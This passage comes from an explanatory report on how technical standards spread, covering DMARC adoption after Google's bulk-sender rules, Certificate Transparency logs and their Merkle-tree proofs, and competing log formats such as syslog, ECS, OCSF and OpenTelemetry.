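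Google's rules also apply only to mail sent to personal Gmail accounts, not to the business accounts that Google hosts under its customers' own domains.

### Google's figures and the domain counts

The best-known evidence for the rules' effect comes from Google. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports figures that Google gave to Forbes: a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users, 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders following good security practice. If the first two figures describe the same year and the same mail, unauthenticated messages fell from about 408 billion to about 143 billion.

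Only Google can count Gmail's incoming mail, so outsiders cannot reproduce these numbers. They are plausible because the penalty fell directly on unauthenticated bulk mail. In 2023 Kumaran cited a separate figure, a 75% fall, for an earlier and looser rule that required some form of authentication.

Senders' own accounts suggest a more modest response. In *The year of Yahooglesoft*, a survey by the email company Mailgun, 49.5% of senders who knew about the rules said they had changed something, and 79% of those had updated their authentication. About 39% of senders who knew about the rules therefore reported updating their authentication, although some of the others may already have complied.

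Researchers outside the mailbox providers count DNS records, which show what domain owners publish but not what happens to their mail. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* reports a scan of popular domains by his company, Palisade, which works on email authentication. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* covers the million most popular domains.

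| Measurement | Domains | Share with a DMARC record | Share of those records asking for action on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues, April 2025 | 100,000 | 55.6% | 48.8% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | 1,000,000 | about 46% | 46.9% |
| Chenard, August 2026 | 99,300 | 58.1% | 64.0% |

The figures in the last column differ partly because the studies use different definitions. Chenard counts domains with a policy of `quarantine` or `reject`. Berezin excludes those that apply the policy to only a percentage of their mail. Länge and colleagues count only valid records, and exclude domains that leave their subdomains at `none`, since a forger could invent a subdomain. Berezin's sample also reaches much further down the popularity ranking. By Chenard's broader count, 37% of the domains he scanned publish a record with a `quarantine` or `reject` policy.

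These shares may understate DMARC's use among domains that handle mail, because the lists rank websites, some of which have no email. After adjusting for popularity, Chenard found DMARC records on 89.4% of domains that receive mail through Microsoft 365 and 80.6% of those using Google's equivalent.

Many domain owners also publish SPF loosely. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025) examined 12 million domains in early 2023, before the bulk-sender rules, and found SPF records on 56.5% of them. But 34.7% of the domains allowed more than 100,000 IP addresses to send their mail. Herr and Levine attribute such broad records to a history of lax enforcement.

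### Why so many owners stop at none

DMARC's growth seems to be slowing. Länge and colleagues found that the share of domains with a record rose from 55.6% in April 2025 to 58.4% in December, and Chenard found 58.1% in a similar sample eight months later. The samples are not identical, so this is only suggestive. The trend in enforcement is less clear. Berezin found that the share of DMARC domains enforcing their policy fell by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. But an earlier study cited by Länge and colleagues found almost 75% of records at `none` in 2021, so enforcement has improved over the longer run.

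The share of DMARC domains with protection is falling because new adopters are less likely to have it, even while individual owners tighten their settings. Länge and colleagues scanned the same domains every day for eight months and found that 89% never changed category. Among domains that had a reporting address but no protection, 1,029 moved to a policy that sends failures to spam and 647 to full rejection, while 164 made the reverse moves. Of the domains that newly adopted DMARC, 63% started with no protection, a higher proportion than among existing users.

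Many of these newcomers appear to have done only what the mailbox providers required. The most common record in Berezin's data, on 58,064 domains, is a bare `p=none` with no reporting address, and another 32,682 domains have the same text without the final semicolon. Together they make up a fifth of the DMARC records he found. These records satisfy the bulk-sender rules, but they don't protect anyone from forgery, and the owner receives no reports.

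Domain owners have sound reasons to begin at `none`. An owner who moves to `reject` too early can lose genuine mail from a forgotten server or supplier, and Herr and Levine say that finding every sender may take many months of reports. They also advise against `reject` for domains whose users post to mailing lists. Some owners seem to have learned the risk from experience. Länge and colleagues found 185 domains that started with a policy of sending failures to spam and then removed their DMARC record. Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for his family, commented under Berezin's article that he feared `quarantine` would worsen his delivery problems and that he had no time to process the reports.

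In Chenard's scan, 20.7% of the domains with DMARC have no address for aggregate reports, so their owners lack the evidence they need to move safely to a stricter policy.

The adoption formula helps explain the pattern if each step is treated as a separate decision. Suppose a bare record costs a firm 1, and preparing to use `reject` safely costs 9 more but is worth only 2 to the firm, because most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise receive forged mail. A penalty of 5 for having no record is enough to secure the first step, but the second would need its own penalty of at least 7. The federal directive required `reject`, so agencies had to take both steps, while the mailbox providers required only a record set to `none`.

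The providers had reason to be lenient. The directive covered a few hundred domains belonging to one government, whereas Gmail receives mail from senders all over the world. If many of them adopted `reject` before they were ready, Gmail users would lose mail they wanted. Google expects to eventually require alignment with both SPF and DKIM, but it has not announced a stricter minimum policy.

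## Certificate Transparency: public logs required by browsers

Browsers must check that websites are genuine, much as mail servers check messages, but they enforce stricter rules. When someone opens the bakery's website, the browser needs a certificate as evidence that the server belongs to the bakery. A certificate is a signed statement linking a domain name to a cryptographic key. Certificate authorities (CAs) issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browser makers keep lists of the CAs they trust, and in general any listed CA can issue a certificate for any website. Another CA's mistake can therefore harm the bakery even if it chose its own CA carefully, and until the 2010s it had no reliable way to find out about such mistakes.

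An intruder entered the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, in June 2011 and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation for the Dutch government, identified 531 of them. DigiNotar's staff noticed some on 19 July, revoked those they could find, and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the breach. But they had missed a certificate covering Google's sites. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011) reports that its serial number did not appear in the CA's own records. In August attackers used it to intercept the connections of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. The certificate came to light when an Iranian user posted on a Google forum that Chrome had warned him about it. Chrome detected it using a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites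 used, a protection few other websites had.

DigiNotar's audit trail was of little help. The log files were on servers the intruder controlled, and investigators found signs of tampering, so they could not treat the absence of suspicious entries as evidence that nothing had happened. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities, and the company went bankrupt that September.

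Certificate Transparency (CT), designed by engineers at Google, moves the record of issued certificates out of the certificate authority's control and into logs that anyone can read. The IETF published it in June 2013 as RFC 6962.

### From request to alert

Suppose the bakery wants a certificate for bakery.example.

1. The CA checks that the bakery controls the domain, then sends a draft of the certificate, called a precertificate, to several logs run by different organisations.
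2. Each log checks that the draft comes from a recognised CA and returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). Under the original design this is a promise to add the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the finished certificate, and the bakery installs it as usual.
4. A visitor's browser checks the CA's signature and the timestamps, and refuses the connection if there are too few.
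5. Monitors, which are programs run by companies and researchers, download every new entry. If an unfamiliar CA has issued a certificate for bakery.example, a monitor can alert the owner.

The logs make a bad certificate harder to hide, but they don't stop a CA from issuing one, and the specification leaves it to the domain owner to get it revoked. An intruder like the one who broke into DigiNotar would now have to log a fraudulent Google certificate before browsers accepted it, and Google could learn of it within about a day, whereas the DigiNotar certificate went unnoticed for seven weeks.

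### An eight-entry log

A log also has to convince outsiders that it has not quietly removed or altered an entry. It does this with a Merkle tree, a structure in which each hash depends on the two below it. Several proposals for AI-agent logs borrow this design. Here is the tree for a log with eight certificates:

```
                  root
               /        \
          H1-4            H5-8
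         /    \          /    \
      H1-2    H3-4    H5-6    H7-8
      /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
     h1  h2  h3  h4  h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The log hashes each certificate to get h1 to h8, then hashes these hashes in pairs, repeating until one value, the root, remains, which it signs. Changing a single letter in any certificate would change the root.

Suppose the bakery's certificate is entry 5. To prove that it is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: h6, H7-8 and H1-4. The checker then does the following:

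1. Hash the certificate to get h5.
2. Combine h5 with h6 to get H5-6.
3. Combine H5-6 with H7-8 to get H5-8.
4. Combine H1-4 with H5-8 and compare the result with the signed root.

If the two hashes match, the certificate is in the log, and the checker has confirmed this without seeing the other seven entries. The hashes supplied for this check are called an inclusion proof. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with a billion entries has about 30 hashes.

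A similar proof shows that a log has only grown. If the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today, yesterday's root was the hash of H1-4 and H5-6. A checker given those two values and H7-8 can recompute yesterday's root and today's, which shows that the first six entries are unchanged.

Browsers usually check only the timestamps. The blog Educated Guesswork points out that this is much less secure than checking the tree, because a timestamp is only the log's promise to include the certificate. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) adds that a dishonest log could show different versions of itself to different people, so users still have to trust its operator to some extent.

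### How logging became compulsory

Chrome introduced the requirement in steps, as Google's *Certificate Transparency* describes. It first covered extended-validation certificates, for which a CA also checks the company's legal identity. If one of these lacked timestamps, Chrome stopped showing the company's name in the address bar, but the site still worked. In 2015, the logs showed that a Symantec brand had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's knowledge. In response, Chrome required Symantec to log every certificate it issued.

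| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | Chrome: extended-validation certificates |
| June 2016 | Chrome: all new Symantec certificates |
| April 2018 | Chrome: all new public certificates |
| October 2018 | Apple: all new public certificates |
| February 2025 | Firefox on desktop computers: public certificates |
| June 2026 | Chrome's rules for CAs: log every public certificate, including those not meant for browsers |

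Under its CT policy, Chrome rejects unlogged certificates but does not treat issuing them as misconduct by the CA. CAs could therefore issue unlogged certificates to customers who did not need them to work in browsers. The June 2026 rule, in Chrome's separate policy for CAs, closes this gap by requiring them to send every certificate to at least one log. DigiCert (2026), one of the largest CAs, announced that it would include even its test certificates.

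Coverage is close to complete because Chrome, Safari and desktop Firefox all reject public certificates that have not been logged, with a few exceptions. Chrome, for example, stops enforcing CT if it has gone 70 days without a fresh list of approved logs, so that an outdated list does not block working sites. Andrew Ayer, whose company SSLMate monitors the logs, reports in *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* (2026) that his database of their contents has grown to 51 terabytes.

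The adoption formula explains why CT spread much further than DMARC. The work fell on a few dozen CAs, whose businesses depended on their certificates working in Chrome, so the gatekeeper's penalty far exceeded their costs. Website owners had to do nothing, whereas DMARC needs millions of domain owners to act. Failing CT also has an automatic consequence, unlike failing DMARC.

### The official successor that nobody ran

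In December 2021 the IETF published version 2 of CT as RFC 9162, which formally made RFC 6962 obsolete. Two of its three authors worked at Google and the third at Sectigo, a large CA. Version 2 tidied the design by giving precertificates a new format that avoided a conflict with the rule against reusing serial numbers, making it easier for logs to adopt new cryptographic algorithms, and allowing websites to send inclusion proofs along with timestamps.

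No public log is known to have adopted version 2 of Certificate Transparency. The IESG's *Document Action* (2021) gave the lack of deployed implementations as a reason for making it experimental. Participants in *Certificate Transparency versions and status of CTv2*, a 2024 discussion on the forum of the non-profit CA Let's Encrypt, knew of no version 2 log. One wrote that Let's Encrypt had no plans to run one, and another that Google and Apple accepted only version 1 logs.

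Version 2 required everyone to switch, because it changed the format CAs submitted, how they submitted it, the log's data structures, and the part of a secure connection that carries timestamps. Browsers would have refused the certificates of a CA that switched alone, so the same penalty that had spread version 1 now discouraged CAs from moving to version 2. A large gain might have persuaded the parties to coordinate, but none of the major changes that Laurie and colleagues list was aimed at the cost of running a log, which troubled log operators most.

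### A cheaper log that CAs could use unchanged

By 2025 Let's Encrypt was issuing more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt's logs cost nearly a million dollars a year. Each half-year's entries filled a database of 7 to 10 terabytes, and monitors sometimes overloaded it by reading in bulk. Logs across the field had also missed their 24-hour deadlines, and browser makers can stop trusting logs that do.

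*The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024) presented a design, developed with Let's Encrypt, that is now called the static interface. CAs submit certificates as before. The log holds each submission for about a second, adds it to the tree, and only then returns the timestamp, so certificates are no longer left waiting to be added after the timestamp is issued. The log stores the tree as ordinary files, each holding up to 256 hashes or certificates, which cheap storage services can deliver to readers without a database. Valsorda estimated that accepting submissions would cost less than $5,000 a year, excluding bandwidth for readers. He avoided any change that would require more timestamps per certificate, because changing browser policy could slow adoption.

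Only the monitors had to rewrite their software. The rest of the field then moved quickly:

- March 2025: Chrome began to accept timestamps from static logs, provided at least one other came from an original-design log, as DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, announced.
- May 2025: DeBlasio wrote in *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (2025) that only one operator had applied to have static logs approved.
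- November 2025: He opened *Discussion* (2025), a thread proposing to drop the condition. Chrome had by then approved static logs from three operators.
- February 2026: Let's Encrypt was due to close its last original-design logs, as McPherrin (2026), in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*, confirmed.

By June 2026 Chrome's policy no longer contained the condition. Other operators can still run original-design logs, and Chrome promised to accept new ones through at least 2026. Having both kinds does little harm, because they hold the same data and a simple proxy can present a static log in the older form.

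The change initially weakened one part of the record. In April 2024, Ayer pointed out that the draft no longer stored each entry's chain of certificates back to a trusted CA, which monitors need to establish which CA is to blame for a bad certificate. The finished specification records the chain's fingerprints, and Ayer himself released version 1.1.0 in March 2026 (*static-ct-api v1.1.0*). Volunteers maintain the specification outside the IETF.

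The certificate search service MerkleMap refused to support the new interface. In *Static Certificate Transparency*, it estimated that a conventional database for Let's Encrypt's logs should cost no more than $200,000 a year, and objected that Chrome's market position had allowed the design to bypass standards bodies. The cost dispute is hard to settle because neither side published a detailed bill, but the savings could be large even by MerkleMap's estimate. The complaint about process is fair, though the standards body had spent years on a replacement that no one deployed. A monitor that ignores static logs will miss any certificate that appears only in them.

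### Few operators, one dominant browser and public names

Chrome requires logs to have 99% availability and completely correct contents (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). Fewer than a dozen organisations run logs that browsers accept, among them Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt. Until April 2022, Chrome required one timestamp from a log run by Google. It now requires two or three timestamps, depending on the certificate's lifetime, from at least two operators. Operators could still collude to hide a certificate, but Google's checks on certificates in use make this riskier for them (Hardenize, *Chrome removes one Google log requirement from CT policy*).

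Google's influence is harder to reduce. Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* explains that other software used Chrome's list of approved logs to run its own checks, which Google never intended, and that Google has stopped adding new logs to the copies it serves to such software. Browser makers also don't always approve the same logs at the same time. Ayer found that some CAs had issued certificates relying on DigiCert logs that Chrome had approved but Apple had not yet, so the certificates failed on Apple devices.

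Logging also publishes every host name in a certificate. If the bakery obtains a certificate for `payroll.bakery.example`, anyone can learn that the address exists. The IETF's working group considered hiding parts of names but moved the idea to a separate document, which never became part of the standard. A certificate for `*.bakery.example` reveals less, but the same key then covers every address under the domain. Some DigiCert customers wanted their host names kept private, but the company's new policy no longer lets them leave a public certificate unlogged.

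### Putting the log inside the certificate

Signatures that resist quantum computers are much larger than today's, and a secure connection carries several of them. In *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), Google described its plan for Merkle Tree Certificates, which replace most of those signatures. A CA signs one root that can cover millions of certificates, and each website sends a short inclusion proof like the three hashes above. A CA cannot issue such a certificate without putting it in a public tree, so logging needs no separate timestamps. In *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*, Benjamin (2025) presented the current design as building on the static interface.

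Google plans to start in early 2027 with organisations that already run approved CT logs, and to admit other CAs later that year. Cloudflare intends to issue these certificates in the first quarter of 2027, but *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reported that its applications to Chrome, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla were all pending. Let's Encrypt has a contract worth more than €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to build its own version (Let's Encrypt, 2026). Apple has committed to the format but, according to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026), adds its own rules, including three extra signatures from outside parties and a maximum lifetime of seven days. The IETF is still writing the specification, so a CA that wants every browser to accept its certificates will have to satisfy the strictest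 browser maker before the standard is finished.

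## Logging formats: from syslog to OpenTelemetry and OCSF

Browsers reject certificates that haven't been logged, but nothing similar enforces ordinary computer logging. Servers, firewalls and programs record logins, errors and changes, and their owners keep these logs to find faults, trace intruders and satisfy auditors. Because owners benefit directly, *a* in the adoption formula is high and few firms need a penalty to keep logs. The difficulty is that each product writes its logs differently.

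### Transport, layout and names

A log standard can specify transport, layout and names. Transport is how records get from the machine that writes them to the owner's storage. Layout is how a record is arranged, so that a program can tell where each item begins and ends. Names are the labels for the items, and a published set of them is a schema.

Inconsistent names cause the most trouble in logging. In a 2023 announcement, Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, gave the example of one visitor's network address arriving from five sources under five labels, including `src`, `client_ip` and `context.user.ip`, so anyone searching for that address must know all five. Ullrich (2012), in *Cyber Security Awareness Month*, called naming a harder problem than layout. Firewalls all record much the same facts, but antivirus companies don't agree on what counts as one family of malware,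 so simply renaming their labels cannot make them match.

### One failed login in five formats

Suppose someone at the address 203.0.113.9 tries to log in to the bakery's server, shop1, as Alice and gets the password wrong. In syslog, the oldest format still in wide use, the server might write:

`<38>Oct 14 09:12:07 shop1 sshd[2211]: Failed password for alice from 203.0.113.9 port 52144 ssh2`

The 38 is the category (4, for security) times 8, plus the severity (6, for information). The date has no year or time zone. Everything after the program's name is an English sentence. Another program might report the same event as "authentication failure" and put the address in a different place, so a search for "Failed password" would miss it.

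The Common Event Format (CEF) comes from ArcSight, which makes security monitoring software. According to AutoRABIT's *Common Event Format (CEF) Data*, a CEF message consists of a syslog header, a CEF header with fields in fixed positions, and a list of labelled values.

`Oct 14 09:12:07 shop1 CEF:0|ExampleCo|LoginWatch|1.0|100|Failed login|5|duser=alice src=203.0.113.9 outcome=failure`

The Elastic Common Schema (ECS) mainly standardizes field names and specifies little about transport. Elastic's *Additional information* lists its four fields for classifying events: kind, category, type and outcome.

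```
{ "@timestamp": "2026-10-14T09:12:07Z",
  "event.kind": "event",
  "event.category": ["authentication"],
  "event.type": ["start"],
  "event.outcome": "failure",
  "user.name": "alice",
  "source.ip": "203.0.113.9",
  "host.name": "shop1" }
```

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) sorts events into numbered classes. Here is the login without some of the required fields:

```
{ "class_uid": 3002,
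  "activity_id": 1,
  "status_id": 2,
  "time": 1791969127000,
  "user": { "name": "alice" },
  "src_endpoint": { "ip": "203.0.113.9" },
  "dst_endpoint": { "hostname": "shop1" } }
```

Class 3002 is authentication, activity 1 is a login and status 2 is failure. The time counts milliseconds since the start of 1970.

OpenTelemetry, a set of tools and formats for collecting data about running software, can carry the original sentence in the body of a record and attach labels to it:

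```
Timestamp:    2026-10-14T09:12:07Z
SeverityText: INFO
Body:         Failed password for alice from 203.0.113.9 port 52144 ssh2
Resource:     host.name = shop1
Attributes:   user.name = alice, source.address = 203.0.113.9
```

| Format | Name for the user | Name for the source address | Where the failure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syslog | none | none | the wording of the sentence |
| CEF | `duser` | `src` | `outcome` |
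| ECS | `user.name` | `source.ip` | `event.outcome` |
| OCSF | `user.name` | `src_endpoint.ip` | `status_id` |
| OpenTelemetry | `user.name` | `source.address` | the body, as no shared field matches ECS's |

None of these five records is signed, so an intruder who controls the server could alter any of them, as happened to the logs at DigiNotar. A better schema makes records easier to search, but an intruder can forge them just as easily.

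### Syslog and the vendors' formats

Unix programmers used syslog for about two decades before the IETF described existing practice in RFC 3164 in 2001. Dark Reading's *Do we need logging standards, or should we just follow the leaders* (2012) dates syslog to the 1980s. The IETF later published a stricter version, RFC 5424, and RFC 6587, which covers sending messages over a more reliable connection. Bozho writes in *The Syslog Hell* that products more often than not implement these RFCs incorrectly, and that many vendors represent the data in their own way.

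Syslog survived because it was easy. In the 2011 IETF mailing-list thread *draft-cloud-log-00 / CEE*, William Heinbockel, who worked on log standards at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, explained that people cannot read binary formats without a tool and that XML, a verbose markup language, added too much overhead. Syslog therefore became the common transport, while its loose layout let others define what the messages contained.

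Several groups tried to create a common format for security events. The Common Intrusion Detection Framework, from the US military's research agency, led to an IETF format for intrusion alerts that, according to Dark Reading, was never really adopted by anyone. MITRE dropped its Common Intrusion Event List early. Dark Reading also counted at least six formats from individual vendors, including CEF and the Log Event Extended Format (LEEF) from Q1 Labs. Like CEF, LEEF has a fixed header and a list of labelled values, but its field for the user is `usrName` instead of `duser`.

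Each vendor designed its format around its own product. Micro Focus' *What is CEF?*, published after the company acquired ArcSight, explains that CEF reduces message layouts to suit how ArcSight's software processes events. A firewall maker that writes its logs in CEF saves ArcSight the work of interpreting them. Because ArcSight published the format, many competitors built importers for it too. This made CEF a useful common format for security devices, though it did not displace LEEF.

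### The abandoned single standard

MITRE began Common Event Expression (CEE) in 2007 to replace this collection with one standard. CEE separated the three layers more carefully than its predecessors, with one document for the names, others for the layout in XML or the simpler JSON, and another for the transport requirements. MITRE argued that common logs would help organisations show compliance with audit requirements, such as US rules on health data and financial reporting. But those rules let each organisation choose its own format, so they didn't push anyone towards CEE.

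The CEE board aimed to agree on a final proposal by the end of 2009 (Chuvakin, 2009), but MITRE did not announce a first beta version until August 2012 (MITRE, 2012). That October, Ullrich thought CEE was promising but noticed few if any makers of log-management products on its board. Logs in the CEE format would have been worth producing only if those companies' products could read them.

The US government organisation that funded CEE stopped doing so in 2013. MITRE attributed this to changing priorities and offered the specifications, rights and website to anyone willing to continue the work. By 2016 Balázs Scheidler, the author of the log program syslog-ng, considered CEE "pretty much dead", in a message that Jim (2016) quoted to other syslog-ng users in *Is there a standard for naming tag/value pairs when parsing*. Scheidler also saw little activity in Project Lumberjack, one of two alternatives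 MITRE had suggested.

CEE ended when it lost its funding, but that probably doesn't explain why nobody rescued it. MITRE gave up several other security standards in the same period, and other organizations took over most of them. According to MITRE's list, two naming schemes for computer systems and their settings went to the US standards agency NIST in 2014, and formats for exchanging threat information went to the standards body OASIS in 2015. CEE had no comparable group of users or vendors ready to take it over. Every maker of log-writing products was expected to change its output before the makers of log-reading products had committed to using CEE, which is the bootstrapping problem again.

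### How OpenTracing and OpenCensus became one

The clearest case of convergence concerns distributed traces, a newer kind of record. When a customer orders a cake on a large website, one program may receive the order, another take the payment and another update the stock. A distributed trace gives the order an identifier that each program passes to the next, so an engineer can follow the order through all of them. To produce a trace, someone must add recording code to every program, which is called instrumentation.

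By 2019 two open-source projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, offered tools for this. Ben Sigelman of Lightstep had co-created OpenTracing, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a non-profit that hosts open-source infrastructure software, had adopted it. OpenCensus came from Google, and Google's *OpenTelemetry* (2019) names Microsoft, Dynatrace, Omnition and Postmates as the other major investors. Josephsen (2019) describes OpenTracing as an interface for programmers, with separate products to interpret the data, and OpenCensus as a fuller implementation that also measured performance.

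The rivalry between OpenTracing and OpenCensus hurt both projects. Sigelman told The Register that some developers found the choice too confusing and adopted neither (*Team OpenCensus or OpenTracing?*, 2019). In *A Brief History of OpenTelemetry (So Far)* (2019), Sigelman, for OpenTracing, and McLean, for OpenCensus, wrote that the biggest problem with either project was that there were two. They announced that both would merge into OpenTelemetry, with Google, Lightstep, Microsoft and Uber represented on its first committees.

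| | OpenTracing | OpenCensus |
|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lightstep's Sigelman and the CNCF | Google, with Microsoft and others |
| What it supplied | An interface for traces | Interface and working libraries for traces and measurements |
| What it gave up | Its separate interface and project | Its libraries, and some features |
| End of the project | January 2022 | July 2023 |

Users of both projects had to migrate. OpenTelemetry's *Sunsetting OpenCensus* warned OpenCensus users that the new project was never meant to include everything in the old one. OpenTelemetry's *OpenCensus Compatibility* records that one loss was the ability to attach labels automatically from the surrounding context. Software bridges let old instrumentation send its data through OpenTelemetry, so a firm could replace its code piece by piece.

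The bridges from OpenTracing and OpenCensus to OpenTelemetry helped the merger, although the first section's formula suggests that a good converter reduces the pressure to merge. They helped because they led in one direction and the old projects had an end date. Sponsors planned to stop developing both old projects by the end of 2019, but this took longer. CNCF (2022) archived OpenTracing once OpenTelemetry had matured, and OpenCensus followed after OpenTelemetry could match its features in the main programming languages. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating OpenCensus compatibility requirements* (2026) announced that new implementations no longer had to support OpenCensus. The requirement will stay in the specification until at least June 2027.

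Several things made this merger easier than that of SPF and Sender ID. Both projects were already open source, and the leaders of each agreed to close it before inviting users to move. The installed base was also small. McLean told The Register that tracing was still new outside very large internet companies. Sigelman and McLean valued having one project more than any new feature, and postponed more ambitious redesigns.

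### What OpenTelemetry does and who uses it

OpenTelemetry covers more than either predecessor. Programmers instrument an application with OpenTelemetry's interface and libraries, which produce traces, logs and metrics (measurements over time, such as orders per minute). A separate program, the Collector, can receive, change and forward this data. The data travels in the OpenTelemetry Protocol (OTLP), and "semantic conventions" define standard names for its fields. A company can therefore send its records to a new analysis product by changing the Collector's settings, without instrumenting its software again.

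CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026), which marked the project's move to the foundation's highest maturity level, reports more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies. OpenTelemetry's JavaScript interface had more than 1.36 billion downloads in the preceding twelve months, and its Python interface had more than 1.3 billion. Downloads are a poor measure of how many organisations use it, because automated systems download the same package every time they rebuild a program, and other software often includes it without the owner choosing it.

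Surveys of organisations give lower and very different figures:

| Survey | Respondents | Use OpenTelemetry in production |
|---|---|---|
| Grafana Labs, 2025 | Not comparable with 2026 in detail | 41% |
| Grafana Labs, 2026 | More than 1,300, recruited online and at industry events | 41% |
| Elastic, for 2026 | More than 500 IT decision-makers | 11%, up from 6% |

Grafana Labs and Elastic both sell products that work with OpenTelemetry. Respondents to Grafana Labs' *Open standards in 2026* (2026) came partly from events such as the CNCF's own conference, where users of its software are likely to be common, so 41% probably overstates use among companies in general. Grafana Labs (2025) had reported the same share a year earlier, yet 47% of the 2026 respondents said they had increased their use. Organisations that already used OpenTelemetry may have expanded their use, or the two groups of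 respondents may differ. Elastic's survey shows quick growth from a low base, and another 36% of its respondents were experimenting.

Traces have a reason to spread within a company that ordinary logs lack, because each instrumented program makes the records of the others more useful. If the payment program isn't instrumented, for example, the trace of the cake order has a gap there. Most of this benefit stays inside the firm that pays for it, whereas a domain owner who adopts strict DMARC mainly protects other people. Companies face almost no consequences for lacking traces, since no outsider refuses their business over it, yet OpenTelemetry has achieved convergence on format and growing use.

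### Elastic's partial donation

The merger of ECS into OpenTelemetry has progressed much less. Elastic published ECS in 2019 and built its security and monitoring products on it. In April 2023 it donated the schema to OpenTelemetry, whose semantic conventions were strong on web requests but weaker on logs and security. OpenTelemetry announced that the two would become one open schema under its control, and that its conventions would succeed ECS. Elastic told customers they could stay on the existing version, which would be frozen, or migrate to the merged schema, where development would continue.

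The current documentation is more cautious. Elastic's *ECS & OpenTelemetry* describes the donation as a "directional decision", not a single event that merged the schemas, and says convergence is not achievable in some areas. One reason is that ECS stores a measurement, such as the number of bytes a program has read from disk, as a field in an event, whereas OpenTelemetry has a separate data model for measurements. Another is that the two projects had already promised to keep different names for the same thing, and changing either name would break software that relies on it.

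Elastic sorts the relations between fields into seven categories, and three examples from its field-by-field comparison show why the categories matter:

- The status code of a web response has the same name and meaning in both schemas, so it needs no translation.
- The size of a response is `http.response.bytes` in ECS and `http.response.size` in OpenTelemetry. A converter can rename it without loss.
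- The field `os.type` exists in both, but its permitted values differ. A search that treats the two as the same can return wrong results without any error message.

Elastic's *OTel Alignment Overview* counts the fields in each group for version 9.3.0 of ECS and version 1.38.0 of OpenTelemetry's conventions. Its rows total 714 ECS fields, of which 136 (19%) match exactly and another 32 (4%) have an equivalent under a different name.

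| Group of fields | Fields in ECS | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections (TLS) | 29 | 26 |
| Web addresses | 14 | 12 |
| Generative AI | 26 | 25 |
| Running processes | 34 | 15 |
| Events, including their outcome | 26 | 0 |
| Threats | 65 | 0 |
| Detection rules | 10 | 0 |
| Vulnerabilities | 13 | 0 |

The total understates the practical overlap, because many ECS fields describe specialised details, such as the internal structure of program files, that most logs never contain. The pattern across the groups is more informative, because the security fields have no matches even though OpenTelemetry's 2023 announcement gave them as one of the main attractions of ECS. OpenTelemetry now has its own eight attributes for security rules, which don't correspond to ECS's ten.

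Alignment has improved where the vocabulary was new. For ECS 9.5.0, Elastic lists 32 generative-AI fields, all matching OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI models, while the event fields still have no match. Elastic added the AI fields to agree with OpenTelemetry, so it had no older names to preserve. Elastic also continues to expand the supposedly frozen schema. The release notes include new fields for the status of a vulnerability and for labels on a host, and a simpler procedure for proposing additions. Elastic has not withdrawn its commitment to converge, but it still maintains a separate standard for security data.

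### OCSF and the security fields

Security companies had meanwhile started their own schema, OCSF. Splunk and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced it with other vendors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2022, as Cribl's *Three New Standards Compound Security Engineering Challenges* reported. The first version built on an earlier schema from Symantec. Amazon then used OCSF in Security Lake, a service that collects customers' security logs and stores them in that format, so the schema had a large user early on. In November 2024 the project joined the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that also includes the CNCF. OCSF and OpenTelemetry therefore share a parent organisation but are separate projects with separate maintainers.

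They mostly do different jobs. OCSF defines what a security event means and what its fields are called, and leaves transport to others. OpenTelemetry defines how software produces and sends records, and has few names for security events. The bakery could use both for the failed login:

1. The Collector reads the syslog line on shop1 and adds the server's name and the time.
2. It sends the record over OTLP to the bakery's storage.
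3. A conversion program recognises the sentence as a failed login and writes an OCSF record of class 3002.
4. The security team searches the OCSF records, and keeps the original line in case it has to prove what the server wrote.

OpenTelemetry and OCSF share some sponsors. Splunk helped to found OCSF and employs Morgan McLean, who co-created OpenTelemetry, and AWS supports both projects. This overlap suggests that the companies do not regard the projects as rivals.

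OCSF's closer rival is ECS, because both name the same security events. Shortly after OCSF was announced in 2022, an Elastic employee wrote in the company forum thread *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework* that Elastic would keep ECS as its "schema of choice" and was considering converting incoming OCSF records to ECS, as it already did with CEF. The merger of ECS into OpenTelemetry could therefore make OpenTelemetry and OCSF direct competitors. If OpenTelemetry absorbs the ECS fields for events, threats and vulnerabilities, it will have a second vocabulary for most of what OCSF covers. OpenTelemetry and OCSF can remain separate layers partly because that work is unfinished.

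### Buyers, vendors and the cost of translation

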